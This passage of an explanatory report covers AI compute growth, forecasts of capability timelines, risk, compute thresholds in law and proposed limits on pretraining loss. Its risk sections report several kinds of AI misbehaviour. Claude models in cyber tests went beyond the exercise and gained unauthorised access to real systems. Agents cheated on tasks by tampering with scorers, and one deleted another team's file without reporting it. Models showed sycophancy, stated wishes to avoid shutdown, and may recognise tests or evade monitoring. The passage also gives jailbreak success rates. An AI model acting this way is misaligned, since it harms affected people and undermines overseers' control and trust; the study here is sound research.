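The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than it was. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin.

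Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Epoch AI had named the same two in its 2024 projection. Supply can still jump when a new design arrives. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

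If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips has to double every year. That could continue for a while. According to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training would have taken 0.2% of that. Four doublings would raise the share to about 3%. The share can't double forever, and once it stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

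Money limits the supply of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues note that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release and early 2026. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, 1.8 times the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. With 49% more performance per dollar, that increase buys about 2.7 times as much computing power, close to the measured growth in chip sales. To return to sixfold growth, companies would have to quadruple their spending every year.

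Even the present pace will be hard to sustain. Four more years of 1.8-fold growth would take these four companies' capital spending to nearly $8 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the US economy now produces. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that capital spending by the four and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financing could still become the main obstacle by 2029 or 2030.

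Slower growth in chips would not by itself rule out the 2024 projection. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 1.8-fold a year, it would reach about 210 million H100-equivalents by mid-2030, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 8% of that stock's yearly capacity. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company with that share could complete such a run, but only by using more than half of its chips for a year. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* is more optimistic and projects that growth will continue until 2030, with frontier models that require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

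People have often predicted the end of a trend too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives examples from solar power, birth rates and METR's time horizons, and suggests expecting a trend that nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. In the version of the rule used there, a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Rapid compute growth began about 16 years ago, so the rule gives it a 20% chance of ending by late 2030. But the blog recommends the rule only for forecasters without a good model of the process, and compute growth is better understood than most trends. The spending figures alone suggest that the chance of a marked slowdown by then is well above 20%.

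### Training, experiments and customers

A company can postpone a slowdown in training compute by devoting more of its chips to final training runs. At OpenAI, these runs take only about a tenth of research spending. Raising that share to 40% would allow a run four times as large, equal to about ten months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate, but would leave a third less for experiments.

Serving customers takes the same chips as training. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Newer chips help, since the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Still, a company that moves chips from serving customers to training loses revenue it could use to buy more chips.

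OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply for some years if they take a larger share, as OpenAI did that year.

### A model in which capabilities slow with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how slower compute growth would affect time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The analysis starts from the fact that, from 2019 to 2025, time horizon grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, and so did the total compute that companies used for training and experiments.

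1. Time horizon Y depends on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of methods and F is an unknown function.
2. Experiments produce better methods. The rate of improvement, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that experiments pay off more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly.
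3. The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. When E grows steadily, efficiency therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of compute, then

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where growth is logarithmic and s is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.

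5. Y and compute both grew at constant rates, so s must have been constant too. Time horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.454, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. The logarithmic growth rate of time horizon should then be 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89, times that of compute. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which by this formula requires compute to grow 3.8-fold a year, close to the measured rates. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

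Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also looked at models that differ in compute but share the same methods. They used several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and they measured Llama's time horizons directly and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. If the theory is right, the logarithm of time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families.

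The relationship roughly held over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between model families and between benchmarks. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text and the largest had too little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and some of the flattening remained.

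One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. As a result, the forecast has AI completing tasks that take a person one month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability on such tasks, the delay is seven years.

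Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later on the old trend would arrive a year late, and one due four years later would arrive four years late. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which extra compute brings diminishing gains, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results might suggest. In that version, the milestone of completing one-week tasks with 50% reliability slips by seven years instead of two.

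### How the forecast has held up

The first of the two facts no longer holds. Epoch AI found that time horizon began growing faster in late 2024, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. By the formula above, that pace would have required compute to grow 8- to 10-fold a year. You's spending figures, adjusted for better chips, suggest that it grew only about 4.5-fold a year at OpenAI and 6-fold at Anthropic. The model therefore can't account for the whole acceleration.

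The delay is also shorter if the trend is faster. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes when METR added it in December 2025. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is five doublings longer. At seven months per doubling, models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in late 2028, after OpenAI's expected slowdown begins. At four months per doubling, they would reach them in about August 2027, before the slowdown begins, so it would not delay that milestone, though it could delay later ones.

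### Research labour as a second input

Another weakness of Whitfill and colleagues' main model is that experiment compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. In an appendix, they add human researchers, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and experiment compute 0.33, and assume that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. This barely changes the result, since halving compute growth still slows time horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

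Adding AI researchers could change it much more. With the same weights, the pace of progress is proportional to

1.31 × ln(compute growth) + 0.64 × ln(labour growth)

The table applies this formula to several cases, with labour measured by how much research people or AI systems can do.

| Compute growth per year | Labour growth per year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 100% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 57% |
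| 2× | 6.7× | 100% |
| 2× | 10× | 112% |
| 4× | 10× | 155% |

If AI made research labour grow about sevenfold a year, progress would keep its old pace even if compute growth halved. Such growth is conceivable, since Cotra roughly estimates that AI has already multiplied labour at Anthropic about tenfold. But the formula describes a steady state that takes time to reach, and its weights are uncertain. If researchers don't have enough chips to test their ideas, extra labour adds little and the original forecast is more accurate.

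Estimates differ on how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI rather than from growth in research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. His model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute a weight of 0.45. If both doubled, progress would double, but the extra labour alone would have raised it only 1.46-fold. Allowing for this growth in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that a 1.6-fold engineering speed-up raises the overall pace of progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold.

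Anthropic's McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even without much larger training runs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a slowdown limited to the largest training runs might not slow progress much.

### Forecasts based on compute

Forecasters have long used compute trends to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. It estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute the training would take. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, for example, it does about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Her highest estimate, based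 on the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, was about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to figures in between, and her median date was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

The lowest anchor was too low, since GPT-4 used more than 10^24 FLOP without transforming the economy. The bigger problem was Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, about a fivefold gain over six years. At the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss, the gain would be nearly 400-fold, and at their later estimate of sixfold a year it would be 47,000-fold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 could therefore match one trained using 2020 methods with anywhere from 4 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. With that much uncertainty, even an accurate biological anchor would give only a vague date.

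Newer forecasting models still use effective compute but replace the biological comparison with measurements of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how steeply time horizon will rise with effective compute. The group now prefers to base its estimate on how much AI speeds up engineers. If AI makes engineers work 1.5 times as fast, the added speed is 0.5 times their normal speed, and the method extrapolates how often that added speed doubles.

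In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to shorten their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they infer from the report that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

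| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending AI's effect on software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model of a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
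| The group's full model, limited to cases with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The date from Davidson's model is conditional on a software intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude. The group's own model also did not predict the acceleration. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation.

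If they are right about 2027, the AI researchers would arrive before OpenAI's projected compute slowdown and could offset at least part of its effect. If the acceleration stalls for lack of experiments, compute growth will matter much more, and the forecast of Whitfill and colleagues will be a better guide to the years after 2028.

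## What compute growth says about risk

More training compute makes AI models more capable, and more capable models could do more harm. But compute alone is a poor guide to how much harm a model will do, which also depends on how developers train it, how well its safeguards work and who has access to it. Lawmakers still use compute to pick out the models that need scrutiny, partly because developers can calculate it before training begins. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began debating limits on pretraining loss or capability instead.

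### From compute to capability to harm

The argument that compute growth raises risk depends on three claims: that compute increases capability, that capability makes harm possible, and that safeguards won't prevent all of that harm.

Experiments provide strong evidence that more compute lowers pretraining loss, and models with lower loss tend to score better on benchmarks. The effect of more compute on any one skill is harder to predict. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, treats training compute as a reasonable basis for estimating a model's basic abilities but not its final ones, because later training can add a lot of capability with little compute.

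More capable models can do more harm because many skills have both good and bad uses. A model that can find security flaws for a company can also find them for an attacker. Some of the clearest evidence comes from tests that went wrong. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

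Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as serious.

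These incidents show that recent models can break into real systems. They don't measure the risk in ordinary use, because the testers had turned off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's generally available models.

Safeguards vary a lot between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, measures how often a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions) gets help with chemical weapons. A single attempt works 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, someone who tried 20 times would have a 69% chance of at least one success with Neon and a 25% chance with Astra. A company can also ban a user who keeps trying. Someone who succeeded would still need materials, skill and intent to carry out an attack.

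The evidence is therefore strongest for the link between compute and capability, and weakest for how much of the harm a model could cause will actually occur. For example, nobody can use a model's training compute to calculate how often its safeguards will fail.

### Harmful behaviour in larger models

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, so researchers have tested whether bad behaviour becomes more common with scale. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions that other language models had helped to write. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion, which is called sycophancy. The largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and natural language processing research. Larger models also more often expressed a wish to acquire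 resources or protect their goals. More reinforcement learning from human ratings didn't remove the sycophancy, and it made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

The models in that study differed mainly in size and amount of reinforcement learning, so the study is better evidence about scale than a comparison of products from different companies. However, it recorded the models' answers to questions, not their behavior when they could act.

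McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* describes the 11 winning tasks. In one, a model had to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to recite the original. Wei and colleagues then tested models trained with about five times as much compute. Performance fell with scale and then recovered on six of the 11 tasks, but kept falling on four. A trend measured on small models can therefore reverse in larger ones. Some behaviour, such as the toxicity of Gopher and Chinchilla, hardly changes.

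The newest tests cover agents, which take actions on a computer. Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

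| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates can't be matched to training compute because the developers haven't published it for these models. The models also differ in their data, RL tasks and safety training, any of which could change how often they cheat. A more capable model may cheat less often because it can finish more of the tasks honestly.

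Of the two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Neon's lower rate could come from more compute, since Google has generally used the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. It could also come from changes Google may have made to its training, since Flash belongs to an earlier generation. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Faisal notes, which suggests that a developer's methods matter a great deal. To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would have to train several sizes of model with the same data, RL tasks and safety training, and test each one.

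Other evidence points to training methods. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment mistakenly rewards cheating, a model of any scale can learn to cheat. More RL compute might strengthen the habit, but fixing the environment would remove the cause.

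Behaviour could still change abruptly in a larger model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of abrupt changes, both in what models can do and in what they tend to do, among the limitations of its assessment.

### Low risk because of limited capability

Growth in capability matters most when a model is judged safe because of what it can't do. The *Risk Report* concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developer did not intend. In October, three METR researchers reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

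The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they had less access than METR staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

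A judgement that a model is safe can quickly become out of date. If it rests on the model being unable to do serious damage, every gain in capability weakens it. A more capable successor might still be safe if the original was safe because good training gave it the right aims. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) cites METR's November estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would have grown by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December.

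The argument also depends on a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and such limits are getting harder to establish. In June METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

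In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A warning threshold is useful because developers can cross it while the risk is still low, which gives them time to improve their safeguards.

Compute growth matters to judgements about risk only through its effect on capability. If methods improve quickly, a safety argument that relies on limited capability can stop holding even though training compute hasn't grown.

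### How capabilities spread

Falling compute requirements also change who can build a dangerous model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of capability, and the performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the same budget.

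If each year methods become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar, as on Epoch AI's dashboard, effective compute per dollar grows about 4.5-fold a year. The table starts with a model that costs $100 million to train.

| Years later | Cost of matching the original model | Effective compute from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1× |
| 1 | $22 million | 4.5× |
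| 2 | $5 million | 20× |
| 3 | $1.1 million | 89× |

After three years, many universities and small companies could afford the original level of capability. A leading developer whose budget stayed the same would be far beyond that level. If it also increased its spending 3.5-fold a year, it would have about 3,800 times as much effective compute as at the start. Capabilities can therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead.

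The table may overstate the access effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer with a small budget may not get the full threefold gain.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Testing those developers' models can give governments and other companies time to prepare before more people gain the same capabilities. If a company learns that its model can find flaws in common software, for instance, it can help fix them before less careful developers catch up.

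Open-weight models shorten that period, because people can download them without paying for training and can often remove the safeguards. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

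If those gaps persist, defenders have roughly three to seven months after a capable closed model is released before an open model reaches a similar level. They may have longer if the leading company tests the model for some time before releasing it. Hardware also limits who can run an open model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running it at full size requires expensive hardware, though users can rent the hardware.

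### Compute thresholds in law

Several governments have used training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | in force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | in force since January 2026 |

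The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk on other grounds.

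SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and RL. Only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. A threshold identifies models for closer examination, and tests of those models then determine what precautions they need. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position because compute is essential for training, easy to quantify and possible to verify afterwards. A threshold also spares academics and small companies, because they can't afford training runs above it.

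Timing is probably the best of these reasons. Developers can't benchmark a model before it exists, but once they have chosen the number of parameters and tokens, they can use the 6ND rule to estimate its pretraining compute months in advance. A regulator can then ask for security measures and a testing plan before training starts.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Small models keep outperforming larger, older ones. In one of Hooker's examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out the year before. By the 6ND rule, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon took about 4 × 10^24, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute.

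Defenders of thresholds can reply that this comparison doesn't matter much for a first filter, because neither model was at the frontier. If new dangers appear first in the models with the most compute, a threshold near the top will catch those models, and regulators can adjust it as methods improve. This argument depends on the assumption that the most capable models use the most compute.

Hooker also objects that developers can raise capability in ways that a count of training FLOP misses, such as better data or more computation when the model answers. RL has strengthened this objection. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods of 2024 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training stays at $2 million. If compute is proportional to cost, a model that once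 took 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.2 × 10^25. With no loss of performance, it would fall below California's threshold but stay above the EU's.

Hooker also objects that FLOP is hard to count consistently. Regulators have to decide how to treat synthetic data, a larger model used for distillation, or a model that combines several earlier ones. Clear accounting rules can settle many of these cases, but two models with the same FLOP may still pose very different risks. Hooker therefore favours combining compute with other measures of risk and setting thresholds relative to current models.

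A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year if training compute keeps growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The first model Epoch AI knew to have done so was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
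|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

The median projection assumes that the largest training run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year. It counts each new training run once, so a regulator that treated every later version as a separate model would have more models to oversee. However, Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that fewer models may have passed 10^26 FLOP than outsiders expected.

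Epoch AI points out that regulators would have to cope with the larger number of models or raise the threshold. But a single compute threshold can't keep catching only the largest training runs while also catching every model as capable as a 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. To catch only the largest runs, it would have to rise with them, from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to about 2 × 10^29 in 2030. To catch every model with that 2025 level of capability, it would have to fall as methods improved. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would be down to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by 2030, which would bring in a huge number of models.

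Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 53. This is a more serious problem for the law than covering too many models, which wastes effort, because the threshold is meant to identify the most capable models and it misses some of them. Duties that apply to the developer can still hold if it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but those that apply to each frontier model don't cover a model below it, however capable that model is.

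The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many such models, though Anthropic hasn't published figures for each one. A lower threshold only delays the problem. Compute is still a useful early warning, but the experience of 2026 supports Hooker's view that it shouldn't be the only test. A law could also cover any model that passes a capability threshold, or any developer that spends a great deal on AI research.

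### Proposals to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed "common limits" for AI developers, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and would then set the next limit. As an example of a suitable milestone, he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

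Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit because it reflects improvements in pretraining methods and data as well as larger runs. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers it a much better basis than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, so they would often know before a large run whether it was likely to cross the limit.

Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent. KIberblick reports that when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027. In a passage Davidmanheim quotes, he expects models with losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have new abilities, be harder to audit, and be more aware of being tested.

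If loss keeps falling at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, OpenAI's loss will fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. At the slower rate of 2022 to 2025, it would take about three years. The rate for 2026 comes from only a few models, so either estimate could be very wrong.

Pachocki himself names the main weaknesses of loss as a measure, including that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

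- Loss misses the gains from RL. A falling limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which had lower loss, before it stopped o3, which was more capable.
- Developers could get around the limit cheaply, by making the loss figure worse without making the model any weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push developers to rely more on RL, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He cites the flawed environments behind some recent incidents.

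The scores of OpenAI's own models support the first objection well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A limit on loss would therefore slow one source of progress without capping capability.

The objection about gaming is also right in principle, but auditors could make gaming harder. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that independent experts inspect the training data and code, and briefly train the model further to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could change the loss on ordinary text.

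The evidence for Kaplan's third objection is more limited. Flawed environments can cause bad behaviour, but better ones might reduce the problem, so RL isn't necessarily more dangerous than pretraining. The objection is strongest if a company under pressure responds to the limit by adding RL tasks faster than it can check them.

Larsen and colleagues still think that a limit on loss, enforced by a reasonable third party, would be better than no limit. They worry more about what would happen when it ended, because developers could keep improving their methods during the pause and then use all the improvements at once. If methods became 3 times as efficient and available training compute grew fivefold during a one-year pause, a developer could immediately train a model with 15 times as much effective compute. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.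 They also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Kaplan wants developers to track three other measures alongside loss:

- **Capability after all training**, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would include gains from RL, but scores have wide margins of error and are available only once there is a model to test.
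- **Ability to evade monitoring.** This is closer to actual harm than a general capability score, because it tests whether a safeguard would work. A model that recognises a test might behave differently from how it would in real use.
- **How much AI speeds up AI research.** This is the most direct measure of whether progress is about to run away from its developers. But as METR's work at Anthropic showed, it is hard to estimate, and outsiders need confidential data to check it.

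Kaplan proposes that independent auditors inside the companies verify these figures. Anthropic has begun publishing some related data in its proposed measurements of the pace of development. The data include the share of its research that AI performs and how well its staff can oversee AI agents.

The measures could also support a limit on how companies use new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period after training, during which a company wouldn't use a frontier-advancing internal model to build more capable AI. His separate essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) recommends that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, along with risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators.

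A waiting period avoids some of the problems with limits on loss, since it applies no matter how a company made the model more capable. But the company would still have to judge which models advance the frontier, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that its newest one doesn't. The model would be just as capable when the period ended, so the delay would help only if people used the time to test the model and improve the safeguards.

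## How far the comparison with emissions growth holds

Training compute resembles greenhouse gas emissions in that it is measurable, keeps rising, and may add to a risk that everyone shares. The comparison is much weaker for calculating harm, because warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) people have emitted, while no known formula converts compute into harm. Developers also get several times more capability from each FLOP every year, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time, unlike a fixed limit on emissions.

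The question here is whether compute plays the same part in AI risk as emissions do in climate change. The carbon that data centres emit is a separate subject.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from spring 2023, compares AI risk with climate change because in each case a single factor leads to many harms. Greenhouse gases cause heat waves, droughts and rising seas, and greater AI capability could cause misinformation, job losses and loss of human control. Each factor also has many sources. Transport, rice farming and cement all add greenhouse gases, while bigger budgets, better training methods and custom chips all add capability. With so many contributors, only governments can get everyone to stop, and they may need international agreements.

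Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, makes a narrower comparison, between emissions and compute. Cloud companies already meter and bill the use of chips by the hour, so a regulator could measure compute much as it measures CO2 at a smokestack. Second Thoughts instead compares greenhouse gases with capability, whatever its source, and compute is only one source. Most of the objections below apply to Christoph's version.

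### From emissions to damage, and from compute to harm

| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people add | CO2 emissions (tonnes) | Training compute (FLOP) |
| First effect | CO2 concentration in the air | Pretraining loss |
| Second effect | Warming (°C) | Capability (benchmark scores, time horizon) |
| Result | Damage to people and nature | Harm from misuse, accidents or loss of control |

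Scientists have measured much of the climate chain. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Therefore

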